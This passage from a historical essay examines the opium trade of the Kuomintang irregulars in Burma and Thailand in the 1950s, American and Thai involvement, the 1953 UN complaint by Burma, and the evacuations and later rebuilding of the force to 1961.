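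The army could protect mule trains with armed escorts and keep competitors off the track on a scale no merchant could match. Garland Williams, a former supervisor in the US Federal Bureau of Narcotics, studied the region's drug traffic at the end of the decade. In a report that Marshall quotes, he wrote that the KMT guerrillas had taken on "almost exclusive responsibility" for moving opium out of the Shan States.

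Some of the opium may have gone by air. Corson, the marine officer who criticised Operation Paper, said that aircraft under contract to OPC carried opium from the irregulars' forward base to Bangkok, and that the pilots often acted as go-betweens with the buyers. Wayland Speer, a narcotics bureau agent who toured the Far East in 1954, spoke to the top pilot in Thailand of Civil Air Transport, the CIA's airline. The pilot said that a Taiwanese co-pilot and other Nationalists had tried to recruit him to fly twelve tons of opium out of Burma. But he also said that the airline's planes in Thailand generally carried no opium, because the Thai air force flew it and did not tolerate competition. The pilot had reason to clear his employer, and the bureau held numerous other reports of smuggling by the airline's staff.

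Some opium did leave Burma by air, but probably only a minor part of the trade. McCoy overstates the change when he claims that in the 1950s "modern aircraft replaced mules". Williams still described caravans and vehicles as the main transport and mentioned aircraft only as something people reported. The biggest single shipment on record from these years crossed a river into Thailand by boat in 1955.

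Arms and opium used the same routes in opposite directions. In 1952 the American ambassador in Rangoon reported that opium was moving into Thailand, and supplies north out of it, with the apparent tacit approval of the Thai authorities, who probably profited. Mules that had carried opium down to the border could carry rifles and ammunition back, and the same police could guard both cargoes. Some newspapers described a direct exchange. The London *Observer* wrote of a "guns for opium trade" in which certain Americans were making money. In 1953 *The New York Times* reported a Burmese intelligence claim that a company with offices in Bangkok (Sea Supply, a CIA front) was dropping arms to the irregulars in return for gold, tungsten ore and opium.

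It is well established that the weapons and the opium travelled the same route, but less certain that one was traded for the other. Washington had approved the weapons as aid, so nobody needed to pay for them with opium. But a pilot or Thai officer who handled them might have demanded payment, and the irregulars had more reason to pay after August 1951, when official deliveries supposedly ended.

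### Phao's police

The most important dealer on the Thai side was Phao Sriyanon, who became director-general of the police in 1951. Phao led one of the two military factions that had dominated Thailand since the coup of November 1947, and Sarit Thanarat, an army general, led the other. Phao commanded about 40,000 police, while the army had 45,000 men. McCoy explains that officers' salaries were so low that every faction needed an outside income. The two men divided most of the spoils without much trouble but fought over opium.

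In 1950 an army convoy carrying opium approached the railhead at Lampang, in northern Thailand. Phao's police surrounded it and demanded the cargo, saying narcotics were police business. The soldiers threatened to shoot their way through, and the police brought up heavy machine guns. After two days Phao and Sarit arrived and together escorted the opium to Bangkok, where it disappeared.

American aid then favoured Phao. From 1951 Sea Supply gave his police arms, aircraft, boats and armoured vehicles, while Sarit's American advisers repeatedly refused to grant the army equipment on the same scale. Because the police also protected Sea Supply's shipments to the irregulars, Phao's officers were in constant touch with people who had opium to sell. McCoy concludes that Phao won a virtual monopoly on Burmese opium exports. But one informant told Speer in Bangkok in 1954 that the Thai army kept tons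 of opium and morphine in its barracks in the city, and the air force had its opium flights. Phao seems to have been the largest of several dealers.

By 1955 his police moved export opium the whole length of the country. Border police escorted the KMT caravans from the frontier to police warehouses in Chiang Mai. Guards then took the opium to Bangkok by train or police aircraft and loaded it onto coastal vessels. The maritime police escorted these vessels out to sea to meet freighters bound for Singapore or Hong Kong.

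The police staged battles with KMT smugglers to make opium for the government monopoly look like legitimately seized contraband. A border patrol would open fire, and the smugglers would drop their loads and run, always unharmed. The police then took the opium to Bangkok and collected a reward worth an eighth of its retail value. Phao liked to lead these expeditions himself.

The largest of these seizures ruined Phao. On the night of 9 July 1955, a squad of border police watched KMT soldiers ferry twenty tons of opium across the Mae Sai river, and rushed them once the last bundles were ashore. The soldiers escaped again. Phao applied for a reward of $1.2 million (nearly $1.5 million, according to Marshall) and then, as deputy finance minister, signed the cheque himself. He told reporters that he had given the money to an informer, who had since fled the country fearing for his life.

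Twenty tons of opium were worth about $1.2 million at the border price the CIA recorded for that year. The "reward" therefore looks very much like an ordinary purchase price, paid by the Thai treasury. It is unknown how much of the money reached the irregulars. The Thai press harshly criticized the story, and Phao lost his finance post in August. Sarit overthrew the government in September 1957, and Phao flew to Switzerland.

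### A gap in the market

The irregulars could sell so much opium because the region's older suppliers were withdrawing. At the first United Nations narcotics conference, in 1946, governments agreed to end exports for non-medical use as soon as possible, and Iran passed a temporary ban on production the same year. Thailand's opium monopoly could still import enough for its customers in 1947, but the government did not expect this to last. That year the government, for the first time, allowed farmers in the northern hills to grow poppy.

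Demand for opium persisted in Thailand, which announced in 1948 that all opium smoking would end by 1953 but then quietly dropped the campaign. Scott notes that in April 1953 the Thai delegate to the United Nations narcotics commission admitted that the country could not afford to give up the opium revenue.

China had been by far the largest opium producer, and its new government set out to eliminate the crop. The first campaign was patchy, because the Communists were also trying to rebuild the economy and fight in Korea. A second, secret campaign began in the summer of 1952, with mass rallies and criminal trials. Marshall, following the historian Zhou Yongming, judges it a remarkable success. Even then, the party postponed action in some minority and border areas, including parts of Yunnan. Officials in Baoshan, a county in Yunnan, ran campaigns in 1952, 1954, 1964 and 1965, which suggests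 that the poppies kept coming back.

Iran also withdrew slowly. It resumed legal production in 1969, and McCoy's notes put the preceding prohibition at thirteen years, so its lasting ban must date from about 1956. Both supplies therefore dwindled over several years, and opium from the Shan hills gradually replaced them.

McCoy argues that the new demand changed how farmers behaved. In a passage reproduced by the blog Exploring Real History (2017), he says a family would always plant rice first, because it could eat the rice if the market failed. It would commit itself to poppy only when it was sure of a buyer, as it finally could be in the early 1950s. Buchanan objects that demand cannot explain why some districts responded ten years before others with the same climate and similar access to buyers. But he accepts that a more reliable market helped, and McCoy writes that the irregulars forced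 production up, so they disagree mostly about emphasis. The shortage made opium worth collecting, and the tax let the army collect it from people who would rather have grown rice.

### How much opium

Nobody measured the harvest. The estimates come from governments with little or no access to the poppy fields, and they often cover different areas.

| Period | What the estimate covers | Tons a year | Where it appears |
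|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Burma | 12.7 | Buchanan |
| Just before the Second World War | Burma | under 40 | McCoy |
| 1955 | Burma | 150 | Buchanan |
| Mid-1950s | Burma, Laos and Yunnan together | about 500 | Marshall, from the US customs commissioner |
| About 1959 | Opium passing through the KMT area of Burma | over 300 | Marshall, from the US ambassador in Bangkok |
| 1962 | Burma | 300 to 400 | McCoy |

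Opium output clearly rose, but the rate of growth depends heavily on the starting point. The 1955 figure is twelve times Buchanan's pre-war number and roughly four times McCoy's. Part of the apparent increase may also be opium that the British had never counted. Buchanan warns that the estimators used no consistent method and frequently revised their figures, and he treats his own table as a guide to trends only. Later estimates are no more certain. For 1968 his table gives Burma 400 tons, while McCoy's notes cite a maximum American figure of 1,000 tons for the end of that decade.

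The safer figure for Burma's opium output in the mid-1950s is the 1955 estimate of 150 tons. No known survey supports the popular claim that output rose from 30 tons at independence in 1948 to 600 tons in the mid-1950s. Thirty tons is possible for 1948, since it falls between the pre-war estimates, but 600 tons is four times the 1955 estimate and more than the customs commissioner estimated for Burma, Laos and Yunnan combined. Buchanan gives 400 to 600 tons for Burma around 1970, and someone may have applied the top of that range to the mid-1950s.

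The claim that the irregulars marketed "almost a third of the world's opium supply" comes from a better source but has little evidence behind it. Scott takes it from the journalist Burton Hersh, who was repeating a remark by Richard Stilwell, the official who oversaw Operation Paper. Stilwell could have known a good deal about the army, but he had no special knowledge of the world's opium supply. In 1970 American drug officials put the world's illicit supply at 1,250 to 1,400 tons a year. A third of that would be over 400 tons, far more than all of Burma seems to have grown in 1955. Even the 300 tons of about 1959 would have been less than a quarter of the 1970 estimate. The army's share could have been higher if the world trade was much smaller in the early 1950s, but no good figure exists for those years. Stilwell's remark shows only that a senior American official knew his allies were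 selling opium on a large scale.

### What else the army lived on

The army could have paid its men by trading a fraction of Burma's opium crop. Paying each of its 12,000 men the 90 baht a month that Taipei allowed in 1950 would have cost about $650,000 a year, at roughly the market rate of twenty baht to the dollar. At 1955 prices, the army could have earned that, before the cost of mules and guards, by buying some fifteen tons of opium in the hills and selling it at the border. That was a tenth of Burma's estimated crop. Taipei's entire 1950 allowance, $120,000 a year at the same rate, equalled the profit on less than three tons.

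So opium alone could have met the payroll, but whether it did depends on how much the officers kept. Cowell wrote after his 1958 visit that the trade was lucrative enough to maintain a small army and earn its officers high profits, but he gave no financial accounts. Neither an officer who sold a few mule-loads privately nor the merchant who bought them would have recorded the sale.

Weapons were harder to replace. In March 1952 Li Mi met a Karen rebel commander in Bangkok and agreed to exchange arms for rice and military help. But according to Shan News' *The Secret Army*, the irregulars were running short of spare weapons because the Americans had stopped their supply operations the year before. Li Mi hoped the Karen alliance would give him access to the coast, where ships from Taiwan could land troops and supplies. His search for a port suggests that the army could not buy all the arms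 it needed with opium.

Donations from Thailand's Chinese community may have helped a little. The community was the richest in Asia and had given generously to the KMT until 1948, when opinion began to shift toward the Communists, who were winning the civil war. Phao tried to push Chinese businessmen back toward the KMT, but McCoy says their support lasted only as long as the police intimidated them. There is no good evidence of how much of this money went to the soldiers in Burma.

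Any percentage for opium's share of the army's income would be a guess, because the free American weapons came without invoices, the army paid for rice with worthless receipts, and it collected a good part of its opium as tax. Only the subsidy has a firm figure, which dates from 1950, before the army grew. Opium's share very probably rose after 1951, as American deliveries fell off and there were more men to feed. By 1953 Li Mi could talk of doing without sponsors altogether. He told *Time* that his men could "turn to smuggling or even become bandits" if the alternative was evacuation. He presented this as a new step, but newspapers had been reporting the army's smuggling for three years.

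### Blaming Communist China

The United States officially blamed Beijing for the region's opium. Harry Anslinger, who headed the Federal Bureau of Narcotics from 1930 to 1962, had shown little interest in China as late as May 1951. That month he told the United Nations narcotics commission that most of the heroin seized in America came from Turkey, Italy and Greece. A year later, when anti-Communist feeling was strong before an American election, he told the commission that Communist China was producing more than 4,000 tons of opium a year. He said it was selling narcotics to raise money and to undermine the United Nations troops in Korea. He repeated versions of this charge for the rest of his career.

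Marshall went through the bureau's files and found no credible report to support it. Anslinger had no full-time agent in the Far East until 1962. He relied on American military intelligence in occupied Japan and on the Chinese Nationalists, whose own army was selling opium in Burma. The Nationalists also supplied the only "authenticated" samples of mainland opium to the United Nations laboratory. A match between a seized drug and one of these samples counted as evidence against Beijing. The source of the samples came out only in 1963, after the Polish delegate asked about it.

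Anslinger or an aide also cut references to other major Asian suppliers from the bureau's 1952 report. When Anslinger sent Speer to the Far East in 1954 to find evidence against China, Speer titled every report from Bangkok "Red China Traffic in Narcotics—Thailand". The reports implicated Nationalist secret police officers, Thai leaders, American servicemen and only one smuggler who said he got his opium from Yunnan. Scott adds that the bureau had recorded several seizures of Thai monopoly opium in 1949 and 1950, but listed only one in the decade after Operation Paper began. Fewer seizures could have an innocent explanation, but that is not the most likely one given what else was happening in Anslinger's office.

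CIA analysts, however, concluded in 1956 that there was no reliable evidence that the Chinese government permitted or engaged in opium exports, and that the main growing areas in the Far East were in Burma and Laos. They kept the study secret, and when the CIA eventually released it, the longest redaction concerned Thailand. The British also thought Anslinger's claims were false. Collins finds that they said nothing because the accusation against China drew attention away from Burma, their former colony, and they were happy to blame Thailand as the transit country.

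According to Marshall, some opium still came out of Yunnan, and he thinks it possible that a few Chinese officials sold off old stocks through smugglers. But neither would amount to the state conspiracy that Anslinger described.

### Who built the trade?

McCoy and Scott hold the United States largely responsible for the opium boom. McCoy borrows an idea from the economist Walt Rostow, who believed that a large amount of foreign aid could start self-sustaining growth in a stagnant economy. McCoy argues that American support for Phao and the irregulars did this for the opium trade of Burma and Thailand. He does not say that the CIA intended this result. The agency knew what its allies were doing and did nothing to stop them, but he thinks only the CIA can say whether it organised the traffic.

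Scott is more inclined to suspect intent. He points out that the Americans who ran the supply operation had wartime experience in the region and must have known about the 93rd Division's opium dealing. When they took over Civil Air Transport, they still gave majority control of its planes to a bank with links to the KMT. He suggests that some of them may have wanted to revive the drug trade because it supported anti-Communist Chinese businessmen across South-East Asia. He has no document stating this aim, and the bank arrangement also served to hide the airline's real owner. He rejects the idea that the CIA sold the opium for its own income, and thinks it was attracted by an ally that could fund itself.

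The main difficulty for both writers is that the trade was growing before American help arrived. By McCoy's own account, most of the Thai monopoly's opium already came from South-East Asia in 1949, before the irregulars had reached Burma. In May 1950, eight months before Operation Paper began, *The New York Times* reported that Nationalist refugee troops in north-east Burma had been "engaging extensively in opium dealing". Collins puts more weight on the Chinese suppression campaign, which pushed opium out of Yunnan into Burma's borderlands, and on hills that no government had ever controlled. On this view, somebody would have supplied Bangkok's smokers even without the CIA.

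American weapons relieved the Kuomintang irregulars' ammunition shortage of 1950 and let them hold a large territory, where they taxed farmers and escorted caravans. American equipment also strengthened the police chief who bought opium from them. Without that help, somebody would still have traded the opium, but perhaps not an army of 12,000. The trade would probably have grown more slowly, run by many smaller dealers. The United States therefore bears a heavy share of the blame for the trade's scale and for who controlled it.

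American officials also chose to tolerate the trade. "It cannot be denied that we are in the opium trade," a diplomat at the Bangkok embassy told the *Observer* in about 1952. When Williams studied the traffic at the end of the decade, the chief American police adviser in Thailand told him that, as a matter of policy, he never raised narcotics with Thai officials. The adviser also refused to let Williams interview any police.

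Thai officials had their own interest in the opium trade, independent of the United States. After his coup, Sarit expelled the CIA agents attached to Phao's police and gave the police armour to the army. He also needed money to buy the loyalty of his colonels. According to McCoy, Sarit's army held its annual war games in the north in the spring of 1959 and used every available truck and aircraft to collect the opium harvest.

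## Burma's appeal to the United Nations and the first evacuation, 1953 to 1954

By early 1953 the irregulars were fighting the Burmese army on both sides of the Salween, and about a thousand of them had joined the Karen rebels around Mawchi. Burma had been asking friendly governments since mid-1950 to help get the irregulars out, and it now took the matter to the United Nations. Over the next eighteen months, Taipei had to show whether it could order its stranded army to leave.

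### The American demand for an order

Washington was already pressing Taipei before Burma appealed. *KMT Troops in Burma* (Allison, 1952) set out a State Department plan to move the troops through Thailand to Taiwan. Karl Rankin, the American chargé d'affaires in Taipei, warned that Taipei might claim not to control the troops and that Li Mi might control only some of them. He was also convinced that the soldiers would not obey an order to leave unless each received a lump sum in cash. Edwin Stanton, the ambassador in Bangkok, agreed. Allison accepted that cash might be necessary and assumed that soldiers would receive it only after laying down their arms.

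In February 1953 Chiang Kai-shek was in the south of Taiwan and wanted to consult Li Mi before deciding anything. Dulles (1953), the new American secretary of state, told Rankin to fly there if necessary and obtain "unequivocal orders" to Li Mi at once. Chiang did not give them, but on 7 March his foreign minister, George Yeh, said Taipei would suspend its monthly subsidy to Li Mi, do its best to stop private fund-raising for his troops and refuse clearance for further flights from Taiwan to the area. It would also try to persuade Li Mi to keep his men where they were while a fact-finding mission studied whether they could leave.

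Two days later Rankin (1953) explained why Chiang was reluctant to give the order. For three years Taipei had maintained that Li Mi's forces were not under its effective control, and a high Chinese official had recently told Rankin that this was "85 percent true". An order to withdraw would contradict that position, and if an appreciable number of soldiers ignored it, Chiang would lose face abroad and on the Chinese mainland. Rankin added that Taipei expected the Americans might want Li Mi to invade Yunnan again within six months or a year, and hoped to preserve his forces until then.

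The official did not explain the other 15 percent, but Yeh's offer to suspend a subsidy and refuse clearance to aircraft gives some idea of it. The offer implies that Taipei was paying the subsidy and that the aircraft were using its airfields. The subsidy probably gave Taipei less influence than the flights did, since Yeh described it as money for medical supplies and the army could earn far more from opium. The flights were harder to replace because the army could not easily buy weapons with opium.

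Rankin reported on 16 March that Taipei was ready to meet two of Washington's three demands, but would not agree in principle to remove the troops until someone had studied whether this was practicable. The State Department had suggested that a refusal might lead the United States to reconsider its whole policy towards Taiwan, and Rankin asked whether he should tell Chiang so. Although the United States was the only outside government on which Taipei depended, the department was not yet willing to use all its leverage, and told him not to use those words. He could mention that American aid depended on close cooperation, but not in a way that Chiang might take as a threat.

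The promise about flights soon came into doubt too. That spring Dulles heard that people in Taiwan were trying hard to find aircraft for Li Mi and might commandeer planes from Civil Air Transport, the CIA's airline. He told the embassy to prevent it and to warn Yeh that any such flight would have "most serious consequences" for confidence between the two governments.

### The complaint and the resolution

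Burma complained to the United Nations on 25 March, although Chiang's advisers had not believed it would. In the complaint, which the United Nations circulated the next day, Burma asked the General Assembly to recommend that the Security Council condemn the "Kuomintang Government of Formosa" (Taiwan) for aggression and take all necessary steps to end it. This was a lot to ask, because the Nationalists still held China's permanent seat on the Council, with a veto.

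Burma had to prove that Taipei commanded the army. The minutes of the UN General Assembly debate, *Complaint by the Union of Burma regarding aggression against it* (1953), record the evidence that Burma's delegate, Myint Thein, presented on 17 April. Myint Thein said that Li Mi had gone to Taipei in December 1951, reportedly to confer with the chiefs of staff and ask for money and skilled men, and was there again in early March 1953. *The Times* of London had quoted Patrick Soong, the Nationalist chargé in Bangkok, as saying that military headquarters in Taiwan directly commanded the troops. Myint Thein also pointed to the army's rapid growth and its foreign weapons.

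The Government of Burma (1953) also submitted papers that its soldiers had taken from captured or dead irregulars. One was a message of encouragement from Chiang to "Director Li" and his men. Another passed on instructions from the chief of the general staff in Taipei about how small units should operate together. Regimental orders from late 1952 told a battalion to support the Karens and to turn the Shan princes against the government. (In Mong Hsu, according to Myint Thein, the irregulars had replaced the ruling prince with a man of their own choosing and given him a Chinese bride.)

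These papers show that Taipei treated the army as its own. They are weaker evidence that Taipei ordered the war against Burma, because the orders about the Karens and the princes came from officers in the field, who cited only "headquarters". One letter suggests that the army's connection to Taipei could be loose. In November 1952 an officer told a subordinate to borrow money for food, because their funds had not arrived and they were "left to devise ways and means for ourselves".

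Tsiang, the Nationalist delegate, replied that *The Times* had grossly misquoted Soong. He compared Li Mi to Garibaldi, the Italian patriot who led an army of volunteers, and said that Taipei had some influence over Li Mi, and Li Mi over his scattered troops, but that both varied over time. He also claimed that Taipei had not sent a single soldier to reinforce them, but according to McCoy, Li Mi brought back 700 regulars from Taiwan around the start of 1952. Tsiang said that giving an order would not be hard, but that it would not be a sensible way to end the matter. He added that his government found it "psychologically impossible" to condemn the army publicly, even to stop overseas Chinese from giving it money.

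On 23 April the UN General Assembly adopted a milder text than Burma had proposed, by 59 votes to none, with only Nationalist China abstaining. The resolution condemned the presence of "foreign forces" in Burma and declared that they must disarm and either accept internment or leave. It urged all states not to help them stay. It recommended that negotiations continue, but did not accuse Taiwan of aggression or refer the case to the Security Council. The Nationalists could accept the resolution because it left them to negotiate over an army they said they did not control.

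### Four governments in Bangkok

A joint military committee of Burma, Thailand, the United States and Nationalist China began work in Bangkok on 22 May. Jones (1953), then in charge of the American embassy in Taipei, met Li Mi and Yeh a week later. Li Mi presented his order of battle and objected to a ceasefire limited to the area around Mong Hsat. He said that Burmese and Chinese Communists would attack his northern units as soon as they heard of it. He wanted a ceasefire everywhere east of the Salween and the right to keep supplying his men.

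Li Mi told Jones that high blood pressure prevented him from travelling to Bangkok, although Jones thought he looked in excellent health. Li Mi promised to do his utmost to cooperate, but he would still have preferred to see his men properly armed and returned to Yunnan. Jones had the impression that Li Mi, whom Taipei said it could not control, would largely decide Taipei's position in the talks on how to carry out the withdrawal.

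Taipei was also divided. The State Department (1953) told its embassy in late May that Yeh's ministry wanted the troops out, while other groups in the government were pressing to keep them in Burma and go on supplying them. One of these groups, the Continental Operations Department, could act with considerable independence. According to one report, a four-engined Chinese Air Force bomber was already dropping supplies. The State Department considered the individual reports unreliable, but thought that together they cast doubt on whether Taipei would keep its promises. It asked the embassy to tell Yeh of its concern, hoping this would strengthen his position.

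The committee reached a provisional agreement by early July, and then the talks stalled. Under the plan discussed in September, the irregulars would walk to Tachilek in groups of 500, along corridors where both sides would hold their fire. Trucks would take them to Lampang in northern Thailand, and aircraft would fly them to Taiwan. As they left, Burmese troops would occupy six of their bases, including Mong Hsat.

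On 1 September the Nationalist delegate asked the committee to delete the names of the six bases from the plan, saying his government could not establish whether its forces were there. This was hard to believe, since Mong Hsat had been Li Mi's headquarters for nearly three years, and Yeh and a general from the defence ministry had been present when Li Mi showed Jones where his units were. The delegate had also refused to estimate how many men would leave, apart from mentioning a figure of 500. Donovan (1953), who had run American wartime intelligence and was now ambassador in Bangkok, reported that the American on the committee had openly accused the Nationalists of planning a "token evacuation" while trying to keep the bases. Four hours later the Nationalist delegate offered to leave two of the names in the plan.

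On 17 September Burma demanded that at least 5,000 troops leave within 35 days of the signing and the rest within three months. The Nationalists refused, and the Burmese walked out. Walter Bedell Smith, who had tried to stop Operation Paper as director of the CIA, was now acting secretary of state. Smith (1953) sent Taipei a list of minimum terms. Taipei had to order all Chinese troops to leave Burma, move about 2,000 of them over the border by 31 October, and give up the six bases. It then had to disown the irregulars who stayed and declare any regular soldiers among them deserters. If Taipei refused, the United States could no longer support its position effectively. President Eisenhower himself wrote to Chiang on 28 September.

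This was much closer to a threat than anything the State Department had allowed Rankin to say in March, and it partly worked. On 29 October the committee announced that about 2,000 members of the force would leave with their dependants, and that Taipei would disown the rest and stop helping them. Burma stayed off the committee but agreed not to attack the evacuees before 15 November.

The number had come from Taipei, which had estimated in September that 1,500 to 2,000 men would go. In the UN General Assembly debate on 5 November, India's delegate said that this would leave 10,000 armed men whom nobody admitted to commanding. Burma produced a letter from the leader of 3,000 men near Bhamo, who was ready to obey an order to evacuate. The plan made no provision for his men. Tsiang answered that 2,000 was not a limit. He said his government would have preferred to start in August without naming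 a figure, and hoped the first men to leave would persuade others to follow.

### Three departures

The first party walked out of the jungle in November. The Time report *Burma Partial Cure* describes 148 officers and men and two young wives, most of them lean but healthy and some with malaria, tuberculosis or hookworm. Donovan watched the first of them being processed. Two more groups followed over the next six months. The figures below are from the Government of Burma's *Report to the Ninth Session of the United Nations General Assembly* (1954).

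| Phase | Dates | Men | Dependants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 November to 8 December 1953 | 1,810 | 439 |
| Second | 14 February to 19 March 1954 | 2,791 | 659 |
| Third | 1 to 7 May 1954 | 727 | 44 |
| Total | | 5,328 | 1,142 |

Burma complained that the men of the first phase included the sick, the infirm and children dressed as soldiers, and that they had handed over only a few "unserviceable and ancient weapons". The CIA's *Evacuation of Chinese Nationalists from Burma* (1953), a briefing note from early December, also called the weapons mostly junk and reported that Donovan considered the evacuation a farce. An American air attaché had seen a new airstrip under construction in territory that the irregulars held with the Karens. Some of the evacuees were handing out pamphlets for an "Anti-Communist United Forces" that was staying behind. On 8 December the UN General Assembly expressed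 concern that the irregulars had surrendered so few arms.

Observers also complained that some of the supposed Chinese soldiers were local men. This is plausible, because the CIA's *Removal of Chinese Nationalist Troops from Burma* (April 1953) estimated that fewer than half of the irregulars were Chinese and that the others included Shans, Thais and Indians. But the report also predicted that Taiwan would admit only the Chinese. The commander of the first party told *Time* that the men due to follow in the next few weeks were the real core of the force, who still felt bound to obey Taiwan. He had a motive to say so, and nobody seems to have counted how many of the evacuees were Chinese.

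The second phase was more substantial. In January 1954, according to the CIA's *Li Mi's Forces in Burma* (1954), Liu Yuan-lin, who was commanding the army while Li Mi was in Taiwan, agreed to send out another 1,000 soldiers. A spokesman for the troops then offered the committee 2,000 to 3,000 people, including dependants. By the end of February only 970 had left. The ceasefire had ended in some areas by then, and in early March the Burmese army moved into them and carried out some light bombing. Nearly 2,500 people came out in the next three weeks. Some of the increase may reflect the time they needed to reach the assembly points, but the attacks probably helped. This time the irregulars surrendered what Burma called a fair quantity of arms and ammunition.

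Donovan (1954) reported that about 1,000 men who refused to go had run away during the first phase and joined the Karens in the south. The army's representative said they were Second World War veterans from Yunnan and the overseas Chinese communities who wanted to return to their own provinces, not go to distant Taiwan. They later fell out with the Karens, and some of the southern troops made up the third phase of the evacuation.

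In June the British government put the total at 6,900, including about 1,400 dependants. In October an American delegate told the UN General Assembly that the joint committee's final report gave 5,742 troops, 881 dependants, 177 prisoners of war and 186 refugees. The committee counted 414 more soldiers and 261 fewer dependants than Burma did, possibly because the two classified boys in uniform differently.

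### Li Mi disbands his army

On 30 May 1954 Li Mi announced from Taipei that he had dissolved his army. According to Hansard (1954), the record of the British parliament, his reason was that all the troops who obeyed his orders had left. Burma took the announcement to mean that he would accept no responsibility for those who remained. The committee kept its facilities open until 1 September in case more men came forward, but none did.

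Burma estimated that about 6,000 armed irregulars remained, but nobody had counted them. The figure is roughly Burma's estimate of 12,000 minus the evacuees. A British minister told parliament that the 12,000 figure had never been "sacrosanct". He thought many of the local recruits had gone home or turned to banditry once the foreign soldiers left. *Time* had put the original force at 7,000 to 9,000, including hangers-on, which would have left fewer than 4,000. The Nationalists' friends preferred to believe that the army was finished, and the American delegate described the remnants as scattered and disorganised.

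They were organised enough to fight. In late June they tried and failed to take the valley of Mong Ton and Mong Hang, near the Thai border, and about 500 of them besieged the town of Mong Hkak for twelve days. Burma also heard that they were re-enlisting stragglers and that Chinese organisations in Singapore and Bangkok had set aside $600,000 for them, though it admitted such reports might be exaggerated. Burma believed some of the generals had stayed because they had "tasted the fruits of a monopoly in opium". Others did not want to go to Taiwan or were local men with no reason to. On 29 October the UN General Assembly welcomed the departure of nearly 7,000 people and deplored the "considerable foreign forces" still in Burma.

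### Unable or unwilling

There is some evidence that Taipei could not make the army leave. In April 1953 the CIA reported that Li Mi had received definite orders to withdraw and was inventing excuses to avoid complying. But Li Mi was in Taipei that March and again in May, so he was probably within the government's reach when he made many of them. As late as November Taipei had not repudiated him. Tsiang argued that removing him would achieve nothing because other generals would take his place. Tsiang may have been right about the generals in the hills, but Taipei did not try removing Li Mi.

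The size of the evacuation also shows that Taipei clearly had more influence than it had admitted. Its delegate had mentioned 500 men, and Yeh's highest estimate was 2,000, but more than 5,000 soldiers left after the Americans threatened to withdraw their support and the Burmese resumed their attacks. Taipei also broke its promise to stop helping those who stayed. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Republic of China*, an American diplomat wrote in 1961 that the Nationalists would find it hard to admit they had sent men or arms to Burma in breach of their pledges. This does not prove that Taipei meant to break its word in 1953, but the State Department knew even then that some officials in Taipei wanted to.

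Most likely, Taipei could command roughly half of the army and chose not to for most of 1953. The regular Chinese soldiers had reason to obey because Taiwan could offer them passage, a home and perhaps a career. It had nothing to offer Shan recruits it would not admit, and little to offer Yunnanese veterans who wanted to return to Yunnan. Taipei also could not force these men out by withholding money, because they controlled enough of the opium trade to feed themselves. In late January 1954 the CIA had no evidence that any supplies were reaching Burma from Taiwan, yet thousands of irregulars were still in the field.

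## The rebuilt army and the Chinese-Burmese offensive, 1954 to 1961

### The army under Liu Yuan-lin

Burma believed that 6,000 armed irregulars stayed behind in 1954, but there were probably fewer. *五0年代穩定國家的力量* (Liu and Tsou, 劉 and 鄒, 2022), an article for a Taiwanese military journal, puts the number at 3,000 to 4,000, scattered in small bands around Mong Hsat and short of supplies. The article is full of praise for the irregulars' patriotism, but it relies heavily on the defence ministry's history of the border war and on Qin's archival research.

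The Burmese army attacked these bands, and Liu Yuan-lin, who had taken over from Li Mi, abandoned the Mong Hsat area. Liu had close ties to Chiang Kai-shek. According to Generals.dk, a database of officers' careers, he was deputy commander of the president's bodyguard until early 1949. Qin records that Chiang then made him deputy commander of the Eighth Army by personal order, and that Liu entered Burma in February 1950 disguised as a merchant.

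On 1 September 1954 Taiwan's acting foreign minister repeated his government's pledge to give the remaining irregulars no further support. Taipei broke the pledge within months. It renamed the force the Yunnan People's Anti-Communist Volunteer Army, secretly appointed Liu Yuan-lin to command it, and expected him to follow its orders. Generals.dk dates Liu's new command from November.

By 1960 he had nearly 10,000 men along about 300 kilometres of the Chinese border. He divided them into five "armies", each with two or three "divisions". Ly Wen-huan led the Third Army and Tuan Shi-wen the Fifth. The units were smaller than their titles suggest. A regiment could have anything from two dozen men to more than a thousand, and one group of posts in 1960 held an army headquarters, two division headquarters, two regiments and four guerrilla teams, with 334 men in all. The total of nearly 10,000 is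 still plausible, because about 4,400 people left for Taiwan in 1961 and about 5,000 men stayed, although the 4,400 included families.

Many of the new recruits may have been refugees from Yunnan. *Dragon in the golden triangle* (Ngeow 2023), which is based mainly on Chinese military publications, cites a report that more than 140,000 people fled the province at one point during the Great Leap Forward, the disastrous economic campaign that began in 1958. Most later went home. A few thousand recruits from among those who stayed would have been enough to double Liu Yuan-lin's army, even if Taiwan had sent no one.

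### What Taiwan sent

Taiwan had never supplied the irregulars with much by air. Liu and Tsou, following Qin, count thirty flights to Mong Hsat between April 1952 and August 1953, carrying about 40 tons in all. Burmese observers had reported two flights a week. A mule carries about fifty kilograms on a long journey, so 800 mules could have moved the entire airlift. Its value lay in what the planes carried, which was mainly scarce weapons, instructors and ammunition for units that were about to run out. (The last flight came more than five months after Taipei had promised Washington to stop them.)

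Li Mi had also received American money. Liu and Tsou report payments of $75,000 a month from September 1951 to April 1952. According to Ambassador Byroade, all American contact had ended before these payments began. At Taipei's rate of pay, the money would have more than covered 12,000 men. Liu Yuan-lin could not count on any such patron. In the mid-1950s, State Department officials told American staff to "scrupulously avoid contact" with the irregulars (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Burma*).

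It is unclear when Taiwan resumed regular deliveries. The irregulars fought the Burmese for their eastern base in 1955 and fought along the Yunnan border near Ximeng in 1958, under a plan named after the Chinese city of Xi'an. By early 1959 Taiwan's support was large enough to worry the Americans. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, sent to Taipei in February 1961, mentioned that American officials had been warning the Nationalists about it for two years. The irregulars now had an airfield at Mong Pa Liao, near the Mekong, and a supply depot at nearby Keng Lap.

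The American ambassador in Taipei, Everett Drumright, told Chiang that Washington was most worried about the resupply, the build-up of the bases and the "special forces" that Taiwan had sent to Burma. The special forces were probably paratroopers of Taiwan's Wuhan unit. A study of special operations by Cao, Zhang and Xi (曹, 張, 奚) commemorates their part in the border war.

Between deliveries the army lived largely on the opium trade. Olive Yang of Kokang, who had brought Li Mi 300 men, helped the Burmese government push the irregulars out of Kokang in 1953, but then worked with them to move opium to Thailand for the rest of the decade. At 1950s pay and prices, the profit on about twelve tons of opium a year would have covered the wages of 10,000 men, and at least 300 tons a year passed through the irregulars' area. Merchants owned much of that opium, but the irregulars could charge them for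 escorts and passage.

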